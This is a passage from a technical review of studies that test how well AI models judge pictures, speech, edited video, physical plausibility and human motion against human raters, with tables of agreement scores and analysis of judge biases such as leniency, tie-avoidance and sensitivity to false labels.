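A further problem with longer lists is that the winner can depend on which worse option is included. When Chang and colleagues added one of fifty clearly worse images to three good ones, the choice of added image affected which image won in 34 to 46 percent of sets, depending on the judge. When the fifty were near-identical copies of a single worse image, the figure was 9 to 18 percent.

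### When a judge misses the change

If testers alter a feature of a picture and the judge's verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the picture, or it may have looked and missed the change. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound, and argue that testers who overlook it will reject judges that do use the picture.

Their test starts with a picture, a question and a written line of reasoning. The researchers insert one visual error into the text, such as a claim that the tallest bar in a chart is blue when it is not. They then edit the picture so that the claim becomes true. The text is the same, but a judge that uses the picture should now change its verdict. Because some verdicts change for no good reason, the researchers subtract the share that change when they merely re-encode the picture:

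grounding score = share changed by the edit − share changed by re-encoding.

A judge that ignores the picture scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1.

A second measure uses only the original picture. The judge rates the correct text and the text with the error, and the detection rate is how often it rates the correct one higher. If the two texts are equally plausible without the picture, a judge that ignores the picture can succeed at most half the time.

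The researchers tested nine judges on 242 items from four datasets, which gave 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The table shows averages across the datasets for five of the judges.

| Judge | Detection rate | Grounding score | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
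| Llama 3.2 Vision | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.46 |

The last column comes from a short derivation. Under the researchers' assumptions, the detection rate equals the share of original pictures the judge reads correctly, and the share of verdicts changed by the edit equals the share of edited pictures it reads correctly. The difference between these shares is therefore

missed edits = detection rate − grounding score − share changed by re-encoding.

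For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gap between the first two is 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17. Re-encoding accounts for about 0.03 of it, leaving about 0.14.

The grounding score was below the detection rate in all 18 combinations from the two larger datasets, by 0.32 on average. The typical judge there acted on only about 54 percent as many edits as its reading of the original pictures would suggest. Rejecting every judge with a grounding score under 0.20 would have been wrong in at least six of the 36 combinations, because their detection rates were above one half. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 Vision scored 0.00 for grounding on 22 map questions but detected the inserted error every time.

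Khanbayov and Kurban propose that testers always report the detection rate beside the grounding score. A low grounding score is then a false alarm if the detection rate is higher than that of a judge that ignores pictures. This correction needs no further edited images or human labels.

Their evidence supports this rule better than it supports the idea that the edits were too faint. In a follow-up, they changed the bars in charts by different amounts, expecting larger changes to affect more verdicts. Three of four judges showed no such rise, and the fourth's results were nearly flat. The Llama case also has another explanation. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 out of 10 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off that turned them into verdicts.

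The derivation also assumes that when a judge misreads the original picture, it never arrives at the inserted false value. This fails for yes-or-no questions, where any misreading gives the other answer, which is the false value. One of the two larger datasets consists of such questions, so only nine of the 18 results properly test the theory.

The researchers made one prediction in advance, for Qwen3-VL-8B, a judge they had not used before. The grounding score was again below the detection rate on all four datasets. But the detection rate on charts was only 0.21, so we can't tell from the rule whether this judge used the charts.

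### Irrelevant pictures that change verdicts

A changed verdict can also mislead. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to label how a phrase was used in each of 200 sentences. For example, "kicked the bucket" is figurative when it describes someone dying after a long illness. The judges chose among four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal, and were told to decide from the sentence alone.

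Each judge received every sentence without a picture, with a picture of the correct meaning, and with a picture of the opposite meaning. Adding the correct picture changed 20.5 percent of labels, and adding the opposite one changed 19.4 percent. As a control, the researchers kept the picture but deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6 percent.

When the matching and misleading pictures led to different labels, only 37 percent of the differences went towards the meaning shown in the misleading picture. Chance would give 50 percent, so the content may have had some effect, but it did not pull judges towards the meaning shown. Agreement with the human majority barely changed, from 54.4 percent without a picture to 53.7 percent with the matching one and 54.7 percent with the misleading one. The pictures introduced about as many errors as they removed, so an agreement score would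 not have revealed the problem.

Seven of the judges matched human annotators well enough to pass the Alternative Annotator Test in at least one set-up. Their labels were more stable than those of the other six, but a matching picture still changed 15.9 percent of them. The study doesn't show how often a picture would change a person's label, because each person saw only one version of a sentence. It also doesn't show what a wholly unrelated picture would do, because both pictures related to the phrase.

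### A simulated world with known outcomes

To tell which changes should alter a verdict, researchers need to know what happened in the recording. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gets this information from a simulator. Its benchmark, GridWM-Judge, uses small grid worlds in which a character collects objects, opens doors and avoids hazards. The simulator records the exact state at every step and determines whether the task succeeded.

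For each successful run, the researchers changed one thing in the world and replayed the same actions, so that the task failed. A judge should accept the original run and reject the altered one. The researchers also tested changes that affected only the presentation, such as reversing the order of numbered frames, adding visual noise or rewording the prompt. These should not change the judge's verdict. The main measure is the share of matched pairs in which the judge gets both runs right. Random guessing would score 25 percent, and always answering "fail" would score 0.

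Stable verdicts were a poor guide to a judge's quality. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether it saw the frames combined in a storyboard or as separate images, but it accepted only one of 18 successful runs in each format. With storyboards, Qwen3-32B accepted successful and failed runs alike. GPT-4o got both runs right in 22 percent of pairs with storyboards and 72 percent with separate images. However, the prompts also differed between the two formats, and across all ten models the difference between formats was not statistically significant.

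In a separate test with 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 got both runs right 32 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 9 percent. Claude scored below chance, probably because it rejected too many runs. In a smaller version of the test, it accepted a quarter of the successful runs.

The simulator also helps show where a judge's errors come from. On 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 got both runs right 47 percent of the time from pictures and 77 percent of the time from the simulator's record of the states, so many of its errors came from reading the pictures. It still failed on almost a quarter of the pairs when given the correct states, and better vision would not fix those failures.

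### Reliance on the signal and human experience

These tests are harder to build for everyday recordings than for charts and grid worlds. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to edit ordinary photographs by recolouring objects. After seven rounds of improvements, human reviewers accepted only 70 percent of the edits. The researchers required 95 percent, so they dropped the dataset. Making one pillow in a film look firmer without changing anything else would probably be even harder.

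A judge can also pass every test and still disagree with people. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that a judge that always gave the wrong verdict would have a perfect grounding score, because its verdict would change whenever the truth did. A pillow judge could track exactly how far the hand sinks in, yet rate the pillows with the deepest presses as the firmest. The tests would correctly show that it relies on the film, but its ratings would be useless to the shop.

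With softness, even what counts as irrelevant depends on how people perceive it. A tester who assumed that playback speed was irrelevant would penalise a judge for rating a block softer in a faster clip, even though Ujitoko and Kawabe's viewers did the same. For impressions of this kind, people have to rate both versions of the recording, so that the tester can compare the change in the judge's ratings with the change in theirs.

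## How well do models judge pictures and sound?

Judge models should have their best chance of matching human judgements on pictures and sound, because many current models can take in good recordings of both. They do best on content (what a picture shows or a voice says), on whether an item matches a written instruction, and on coarse properties such as speaking speed. They do worse on fine detail, tone of voice, and recognising that two items are equally good. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, though several of the studies tested older models.

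### Pictures graded against a checklist

Meta's Modality Maturity Index, from May 2026, used the same judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for every type of output, so the results for pictures and sound can be compared. Patel and colleagues collected 1,499 outputs from three models that had tools for making images, audio and video. An output counted as correct only if it met all the written criteria, which the human raters did not see. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, estimates how often the judge and the human raters would have agreed by chance.

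| Output | Number | Agreement | Scott's pi | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 519 | 70.9% | 0.34 | 56% |
| Images | 415 | 66.5% | 0.28 | 53% |
| Audio | 284 | 73.6% | 0.45 | 52% |
| Video | 281 | 74.4% | 0.31 | 63% |
| All | 1,499 | 70.8% | 0.41 | 51% |

Video had the highest raw agreement, but more of that agreement was due to chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was similar for images, video and text, so difficulty with seeing probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. Audio had the highest corrected agreement, perhaps because the audio tool was a text-to-speech system and grading its output mostly meant checking the words.

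Patel and colleagues examined a small sample of cases where the judge and the person disagreed. When the judge was stricter, it was usually because the criteria did not allow for a valid way of answering. Letting an output miss some criteria raised agreement to 73.2 percent at most. When the judge was more lenient, most cases involved a request to edit a picture or video, and the result had strayed from the original, even though the judge had received that original. The judge also made plain mistakes, such as taking a 30-second recording to be 20 seconds long. The judge and the image, audio and video tools were all Google models, so the judge may have favoured outputs from its own family.

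Models already judged edited images poorly a year earlier. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 3,725 pairs covering nine tasks, with "tie" as a permitted answer. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with people on 66.5 percent of pairs. Models did particularly badly on edited images, generated sound and generated 3D objects. The dataset excludes pairs on which its three annotators' preferences conflicted, so human disagreement explains little of the shortfall. Those models are now old, but Gemini 3 Flash's lenient grading of edits suggests that the weakness has persisted.

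### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

The least favourable result for visual judging comes from office work. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 852 tasks built from real sessions at an AI startup, in which employees asked a software agent for reports, web pages, slides and spreadsheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the output, reading the text of some files and viewing screenshots of others.

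People and the judge model, Sonnet, scored the same 48 items. On the 24 text items, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.79, and the average scores were close (0.48 from people and 0.50 from Sonnet, on a scale from 0 to 1). On the 24 visual items, the rank correlation was −0.26, and Sonnet gave much lower scores, averaging 0.49 against 0.67 from people.

A negative correlation would mean that the judge tended to prefer what people disliked, but 24 items are too few to show that. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 0.2, so the true value could be zero or slightly positive. The interval for text, about 0.55 to 0.9, doesn't overlap with this one, so the judge very probably matched people less well on these visual items than on the text ones, although all the items came from a single company.

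When GPT-5.4 rescored 1,428 visual outputs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with Sonnet's. Without the human ratings, that figure would have made the visual scores look sound. Two models can share preferences that people don't have, so a second judge model can't replace human raters.

### Misperceiving a picture, or trusting the answer

When a model judge prefers a written answer that contradicts the picture, it may have misperceived the picture or relied on the answer instead of what it perceived. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, from June 2026, measures how often each happens.

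The researchers took correct answers and altered a visual claim, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. The judge had to choose between the correct answer and the altered one. They also asked it directly about the altered detail. When the judge chose the altered answer, they counted a failure of perception if it also got the direct question wrong. If it got the direct question right, they concluded that it could see the detail but had relied on the written answer instead.

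| Judge | Misperceived the picture | Perceived it but chose wrongly | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

Each judge made more than half of its errors on cases where it answered the visual question correctly. A few of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which would inflate the figures in the middle column. The judges were much better at rejecting answers when the reasoning was faulty as well as the visual claim, so they seem to have relied on the quality of the argument to spot bad answers.

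The researchers trained the judge in the last row to rank correct answers first, answers with a visual error second, and answers with both kinds of error last. Compared with Flex-Judge, it accepted a false answer that contradicted its own perception about 46 percent less often, but misperceived the picture only about 29 percent less often. Training a judge to use what it perceives may therefore be easier than training it to perceive more accurately. All three judges are small, with about seven billion parameters, and the proportions may differ in the largest models.

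### Edited clips with sound

Judging a clip with a soundtrack means attending to both picture and sound. In *AVENUE*, Kim, Jang and Yoo (2026) studied automatic edits to short videos. An instruction might be to change only the sound, by adding thunder, or only the picture, by turning it into a cartoon. The judge received the original clip, the edited one, and human-checked notes on what should change and what should stay the same.

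The September 2026 study compared five judges with 13 people on three measures: pairwise agreement, which compares a judge with one person at a time; leave-one-out agreement, which compares a rater with the rest of the group; and Kendall's tau-b, another rank correlation.

| Rater | Pairwise agreement | Leave-one-out agreement | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.1% | 79.2% | 0.55 |
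| Qwen3-Omni | 67.0% | 72.5% | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2% | 73.6% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.0% | 67.7% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.4% | 64.8% | 0.09 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | 56.8% | 58.7% | 0.12 |

The best models are useful substitutes for a single rater, but less so for a panel. On pairwise agreement, Qwen3-Omni is only 4.1 points behind people, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it is a reliable evaluator. But the human figure is easier to approach because inconsistency among individual raters keeps it low. Comparison with the group averages out some of that inconsistency, and the gap grows to 6.7 points. On ranking, Qwen3-Omni reaches about two-thirds of the human figure and Gemini 3.1 Pro about four-fifths.

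The study also has evidence that the judge responds to the sound itself. One of the editing systems, MMAudio, generates a new soundtrack from the picture without receiving the original. Qwen3-Omni gave it 89.5 out of 100 for audio quality but only 39.7 for preserving the original sound when the instruction concerned only the picture. ZETA, which edits the original recording, scored 93.0 for preservation. The judge could therefore tell a good soundtrack from an unchanged one. Gemini 3 Flash had missed similar departures from the original in Meta's test, perhaps because its criteria did not always specify what had to stay the same.

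### Dubbed voices, one quality at a time

An overall verdict on a voice can hide large differences between its qualities. *SPEECHCRITIC* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, September 2026) assessed these qualities separately for dubbed speech. Judges heard an English original and two Japanese versions, chose the better version overall, and then compared the two on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and technical faults. Twenty native Japanese listeners did the same for 290 test pairs, usually with three listeners per pair.

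A randomly chosen listener matched the majority's overall choice 85.8 percent of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because the listener's own vote counts towards the majority. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training, matched the majority on 71.3 percent of the main test pairs. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a much smaller model, reached 73.9 percent after being trained mostly on labels that Gemini had produced with some human guidance.

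The trained judge was right 85.9 percent of the time on clear cases, where listeners were unanimous or nearly so. On subtle cases, where listeners were divided, it was right only 56.9 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. In a two-to-one split, a listener picked at random matches the majority about 67 percent of the time.

To test judgments of individual qualities, the researchers also used VOX-DUB, a public set of 126 comparisons between commercial English-to-Spanish dubbing systems. The scores below are macro-F1, which measures how well a judge identifies each kind of answer ("A", "B" or "tie") without overusing it, averaged equally across the three. Random answers score about 30. The lower human score comes from comparing a listener with the other listeners, and the higher one from comparing a listener with a majority that includes that listener.

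| Quality | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trained judge (Spanish) | Always "tie" | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 26.1 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 50.0–72.3 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 39.1 | 11.4 | 56.4–78.4 |
| Naturalness | 35.9 | 33.4 | 22.6 | 49.0–75.8 |
| Pronunciation | 45.0 | 53.8 | 25.9 | 64.3–77.8 |
| Sound quality | 48.2 | 38.4 | 19.9 | 65.5–79.7 |

Both judges fall short of the lower human figure on every quality. The trained judge comes closest on pronunciation, and Gemini on emotion. The result for voice means little, because 80 percent of the majority verdicts were ties and the listeners often disagreed.

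### Differences that people do not hear

Judges score poorly partly because they rarely call a tie. In the Japanese test, listeners heard no clear difference in 55.1 percent of their comparisons of single qualities, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "tie" in only 19.8 percent. For pronunciation, the figures were 70.4 and 21.5 percent.

Huo and colleagues reduced this fault with simple acoustic measurements. For timing, for example, they measured how much each version's length and loudness pattern differed from the original's. They used 315 human-labelled pairs to turn such measurements into probabilities that listeners would choose A, B or a tie, then gave Gemini these probabilities as hints it could overrule. Its macro-F1 across the five qualities rose from 42.3 to 48.5, and the average gap between its tie rates and people's fell from 35 to 25 percentage points, but its overall choices did not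 detectably improve. The hints seem to have helped mainly by showing the judge how large a difference must be before people notice it.

Ties also account for much of a gap that *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, June 2026) reported. Its 5,175 pairs of recordings test speaking style, speed, emphasis, and the speaker's apparent age and gender. The best of the five judges was an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On speed, where there were no ties, it was right 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.0 percent for people. The table gives accuracy on the other four qualities.

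| Quality | People, real difference | Gemini, real difference | People, tie | Gemini, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86.0% | 79.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% |
| Emphasis | 95.3% | 82.3% | 76.0% | 19.3% |
| Gender | 86.0% | 84.9% | 75.3% | 43.4% |
| Age | 66.7% | 77.5% | 38.7% | 35.5% |

When one recording fit the request better, Gemini did about as well as people on gender and style, better on age, and clearly worse on emphasis, which depends on small changes in pitch, energy and length within one word. When neither recording was better, Gemini usually chose one anyway.

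Jeon and colleagues also conclude that models rely on the words when judging style. Gemini was right 83.8 percent of the time when both speakers said the same words but only 36.6 percent when the words differed, while people scored about 86 percent in both cases. However, the published figures suggest that every tie was among the pairs with different words. Suppose that half the pairs with a real difference used the same words. Gemini's accuracy on the other half must then have been about 74 percent (2 × 79.0 − 83.8). Combining those pairs with twice as many ties gives

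(74.2 + 2 × 18.0) / 3 = 36.7 percent,

almost exactly the reported figure. The same calculation reproduces the figures for the other four models to within 0.1 of a point. The change of words would then have cost Gemini about ten points, and its reluctance to call a tie would explain the rest.

### The same words in a different tone

Tone matters most when it changes which reply suits a sentence. In August 2026, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama tested such cases in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* by recording the same words in two tones, such as angry and sad. (Paralinguistic evidence is everything in speech apart from the words.) The judge heard one recording and chose which of two spoken replies suited it. A judge that used only the words would be right half the time.

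When prompted to attend to emotion, Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.3 percent, the best result among 11 judges. Without that instruction it scored 55.2 percent. Eight people given the same instruction found the task hard, and their median score was 63 percent, so Gemini's performance looks human-level only against that median. Seven students scored between 54 and 72 percent, while one of the researchers correctly answered all 25 items they tried.

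The other task was easy for people. They heard a conversation in which the user became frustrated after one of two requests went wrong, and chose the reply that addressed that request. The words were the same whichever request had caused the frustration. Five people scored between 87.5 and 93.9 percent, while the best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 54.5 percent.

The judges did better when they heard both recordings and matched them to the two replies. On the single sentences, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 65.3 to 91.0 percent. If each recording gave an independent, equally noisy clue, a standard calculation predicts that the extra evidence alone would raise the score to only about 71 percent. The larger rise may be because the judge had tended to favour one reply whatever the tone. When matching, it can't choose the same reply for both recordings.

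Miller and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately, asking each judge to name the emotion and then to choose a reply after reading a description of it. On single-sentence items where Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply from the audio 26 percent of the time. The judges of pictures had a similar fault. They answered a visual question correctly and then did not use the answer. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion, so a better audio encoder might help it more than it would help Gemini.

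The recordings were synthetic, but the pattern of successes and failures on single sentences was nearly the same when the researchers used human speech instead.

### Loudness, richer wording and cheerfulness

A judge may also respond to features of a voice that have little to do with its quality. In September 2026, Huo, Mehta and colleagues, the team behind SpeechCritic, tested six speech judges for this in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*. They changed one feature at a time and asked which clip was better. The table shows the average preference of the five judges that could compare clips, alongside that of 15 listeners. A tie counts as half, so 50 percent means no preference.

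| Change to the clip | Judges preferring it | Listeners preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
| Richer wording, same meaning | 71% | 55% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53% | 41% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40% | 22% |

The researchers call the preference for louder speech a shortcut, because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. But listeners had the same preference, so a judge meant to predict their choices should also favor louder speech. The preference becomes a problem when the verdict is used as a reward, because a speech generator could then score higher just by getting louder.

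The preference for richer wording is harder to defend. Adding silence to the shorter clip or repeating its words made the judges like it slightly less, so they weren't simply favoring length. They still preferred the richer version 70 percent of the time when the other clip was padded with silence to the same length. The judges seem to have given credit for what was said, though they were supposed to assess how the speech sounded.

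Judges favoured emotional speech more than listeners did, by 19 points for sad speech and 12 for happy speech. Huo and colleagues see the clearer problem in happy speech, despite the smaller gap, because judges leaned towards it while listeners leaned towards neutral speech. The human figures come from only 12 to 18 pairs for each change, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Scoring clips one at a time hid many of these effects. One specialised judge, SQ-LLM, gave the louder and quieter clips identical scores when it rated them separately, but preferred the louder one in a direct comparison. The judges' written explanations did little to reveal the effects either, because they rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict. A detailed explanation can even mislead. In the SpeechCritic study, listeners preferred one trained judge's longer explanations to another's, mainly in cases where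 at least some of the verdicts were wrong.

### False labels, order and file format

Developers often give a speech judge extra information, such as the output of an emotion-recognition program. In July 2026, Park, Chan and colleagues tested what happens when that information is wrong (*Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*).

One test gave six model judges recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in eight emotions. From the audio alone, Gemini 3 Flash named the right emotion 47 percent of the time. When it also received a written description that gave the wrong emotion for the clip, its accuracy fell to 10 percent. Four of the other five fell to 5 percent or less. Audio Flamingo 3, the most accurate judge without the description, fell from 68 to 38 percent.

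False labels for the language being spoken had much less effect, and Park and colleagues conclude that judges reject a false label when they can hear that it is wrong. The descriptions included a transcript, though, so a judge could have identified the language by reading. A separate experiment avoided this problem by supplying only the audio and a false label. Gemini never repeated the false language, but it repeated the false emotion for 58 to 85 percent of clips, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. But Audio Flamingo 3, which could identify the language from audio 99 percent of the time, still repeated a false language label for 89 percent of clips when the label appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions.

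The researchers also played pairs of clips in both orders. Gemini 3 Flash chose the clean recording over a noisy one 98 percent of the time. It picked the more natural of two voices only 69 percent of the time, even though people had rated the voices at least one point apart. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-Omni always chose the clip in the same position.

Accuracy also depended on how the audio was sent. In one test, the judge had to pick which of two clips had the same speaker as a third. Gemini was right 88 percent of the time when the clips were joined into one recording. When they were sent as separate files, it always chose the same position and was right half the time. A judge's accuracy in one study may therefore not carry over to a product that sends audio differently.

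### When a judge prefers synthetic speech to the real performance

In October 2026, *DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave a harder task to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest judge in these studies. The model compared computer-generated scenes with recordings of the same scenes from films, podcasts, interviews and other sources, without being told which was which. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and gave a system a win only if the judge chose its version both times.

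ByteDance's SeedAudio scored 75.7 percent against the real recordings for how immersive its Chinese scenes were, and 55.7 percent for its English ones. A score of 50 percent would be a draw. Repeated runs differed by only about one point, so the judge was consistent, but its ratings may still differ from people's.

The judge's verdicts on how well a voice follows instructions are somewhat suspect. The instructions described how the speakers in the real recordings had delivered their lines, so the original performances should fit them almost by definition. Yet SeedAudio scored 62.2 percent against the originals in Chinese and 56.5 percent in English. An earlier Gemini model wrote the descriptions, another model tidied them up, and people reviewed the results. The rewriting may have distorted the descriptions, or the judge may give higher scores to a voice that acts out an instruction more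 obviously than a real speaker would. Hu and colleagues also checked the judge against human preferences. The most informative pairs for that check are those in which the judge preferred the synthetic voice, because they would show whether listeners prefer it too.

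## How well do models judge motion, physics and spatial layout?

Video usually reaches a judge model as a series of still pictures, so the model has to infer movement by comparing them. In tests from 2026, judge models usually recognised which action a clip showed, but they often accepted physically impossible events and did poorly on the movement of individual body parts. Models could answer many questions about spatial layout from a well-chosen camera position but were bad at finding that position on their own.

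### Impossible events in generated video

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether people and models notice when a generated video breaks the laws of physics. The study used real clips, some filmed from outside the action and others from the viewpoint of a person working in a kitchen. Five video generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1, each produced their own version of a clip from its first frame and a caption. Experts found at least one physical error, such as an object vanishing or changing material partway through, in 83.3 percent of the generated videos with an outside view and 93.5 percent of those with a first-person view.

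Sixteen untrained viewers and ten models then judged whether clips looked physically realistic. Half of the clips were real, and the researchers had picked the generated half from videos with clear errors. The score was Youden's J, which here is the share of real clips called realistic minus the share of generated clips called realistic. The human scores below are ranges because each video generator has a separate score.

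| Judge | J, outside views | J, first-person views |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.9–37.1% | 48.4–61.8% |
| Best model result | 19.1% | 9.8% |

People had a balanced accuracy of only 62 percent on the outside views (a J of 24.9 percent), partly because they were supposed to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear error. The best model's balanced accuracy was about 60 percent, although that result may come from clips from a generator whose errors people caught more often.

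The gap was much wider on first-person clips, where people's balanced accuracy reached 81 percent and the best model's was 55 percent. Errors in these clips were easier for people to see, but this did not help the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generators make plainer mistakes in first-person clips because they were trained on less footage of this kind and the camera moves more.

The models' main fault was leniency. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74 percent of the flawed outside views and 90 percent of the flawed first-person views. Models could also give a false reason for rejecting a clip. In one video, a piece of ice sprayed water for no reason and then grew as it melted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cited a shadow that wasn't there.

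### Why more frames barely helped

The researchers gave two models more frames from each clip to test whether gaps between frames explained the poor scores. For each view, they used clips from one generator.

| Judge | Frames supplied | J, outside views | J, first-person views |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Whole clip | 24.9% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1 per second | 13.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 5 per second | 10.5% | 5.6% |
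| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 10 per second | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12 in all | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 in all | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48 in all | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The clips lasted four to eight seconds, so Gemini received between 40 and 80 frames per clip instead of about four to eight. Its score fell on outside views and hardly changed on first-person views. Gaps between frames therefore explain little of the failure. The researchers also looked at the clips and confirmed that many of the missed errors were obvious to a person.

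That leaves the later stages: the encoder, the language model and the final verdict. Giving GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 more time to reason raised J by no more than about two points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder may fail to pass on brief visual details, which reasoning in words cannot restore. Some results fit this idea, since both models had little or no ability to spot errors in slow or moderate events and scored better only when the action was fast or violent.

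But J counts only the final answer, "realistic" or "unrealistic", so a model that detects something odd and still answers "realistic" does no better than one that detects nothing. Telling them apart requires a test in which the judge must also score a flawed video lower than one without flaws.

### Videos with one thing changed

In *CodingVBench*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with newer models. They collected videos for 120 short requests, such as "baby waking up". MiniMax-H3, an ordinary video generator, made a third of the videos, and two language models made the rest by writing programs that draw an animation. Three annotators decided whether each video showed what the request described. Two judge models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same question from eight frames spread over each clip.

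Sol agreed with the annotators on 92.7 percent of the videos and Sonnet on 93.9 percent. However, most videos succeeded, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed on 88.6 percent. Of the 41 videos that failed, Sol rejected 21 and Sonnet 19. Both accepted nearly all the successful videos, so their balanced accuracies were about 75 and 73 percent. These judges are lenient too, though much less so than those in the physics test.

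The researchers then took animations that fulfilled the request and edited the program behind each one so that the animation no longer did. In one kind of edit, the moving object missed its target. For example, an arrow flew smoothly past the bullseye. Each kind of edit had ten pairs of videos. The table shows how often a judge both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

| Edit | Sol, 1 frame | Sol, 4 frames | Sol, 8 frames | Sonnet, 8 frames |
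|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Event or camera movement reversed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Actor frozen | 20% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Camera moving across a frozen scene | 20% | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Moving object misses its target | 40% | 40% | 70% | 40% |

A single frame was enough to judge layout but not movement. Sol still matched the annotators on 91.1 percent of the ordinary videos when it saw only the middle frame, so high agreement on such videos doesn't show that a judge can tell whether anything moved.

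With eight frames, Sol scored the original higher than the edited version in all 50 pairs, but got both verdicts right in only 45. In the other five, it either accepted both videos or rejected both. Sonnet ranked 46 pairs correctly and got both verdicts right in 38. Some of the judges' leniency therefore comes from their cut-off for accepting a video. A developer could reduce that leniency by adjusting the cut-off or having the judge compare videos in pairs.

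The benefit of extra frames is consistent with the physics test because the two experiments cover different ranges. Zhu and colleagues went from one frame to eight, which is roughly where Gemini's range began in the physics test. Together, the results suggest that a handful of frames is enough to show whether an event took place, and that models make little use of the finer detail in additional frames. The newer judges also had an easier task, because they were told which event to look for and the edited videos were animations with one deliberate fault. Their success doesn't show that they would detect melting ice getting bigger in a realistic video.

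### Whole actions and single limbs

*NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, June 2026) shows more clearly where models and people disagree. It compared Gemini 3.1 Flash with people as judges of computer-generated human movement. In each clip, an animated human figure carried out a written instruction, and the judges rated how realistic the movement was and how well it fitted the instruction.

The researchers used three levels of difficulty, with three motion generators at each. Clips at the easiest level showed one action, those at the next showed several in sequence, and the hardest level specified what particular body parts should do and when. The table shows Pearson correlations, which depend on the size of differences as well as their order.

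| Measure | Single actions | Chained actions | Body-part detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clips | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Correlation on individual clips | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Same answer as people | 80% | 56% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Correlation across generators | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.15 |

Chance agreement works out at about 33 percent at every level, so 40 percent on body-part detail is little better than guessing.

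On chained actions, the judge was mediocre on individual clips, but its average scores for the generators matched people's almost perfectly. This can happen because errors on single clips tend to cancel out in an average, as long as they don't favour one generator. Similarly, members of Inbasekar and colleagues' panel often disagreed about a pair of videos but together produced a clear ranking.

However, the evidence for reliable ranking is weak. Three generators can be ordered in only six ways, so a judge guessing at random would get the order right one time in six. The correlation of −0.15 also doesn't mean that the judge preferred what people disliked, as Cao and colleagues suggest. With only three generators, one would expect a value that close to zero from scores unrelated to people's.

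The judge's own weakness may not be the only reason it did so much worse on body parts. Before building their own test, the researchers had three specialists in human motion answer 150 questions from an older one. The specialists matched its official answers 65 percent of the time on actions, 57 percent on direction and only 37 percent on body parts. Some labels were hard to separate, such as "hand" and "arm", and in some questions it was unclear whose left or right was meant. If people also disagree about the new clips, no judge could match them closely. The single fixed camera view may also have contributed, because it hides limbs behind the body.

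When the researchers gave commercial models multiple-choice questions about similar clips, the models scored 73.8 out of 100 on body parts but only 50.7 on the direction of movement. So the judge's trouble doesn't seem to come simply from not knowing which limb is which. Judging the hardest clips meant following a particular limb and telling when and in which direction it moved.

### Programs that measure the movement

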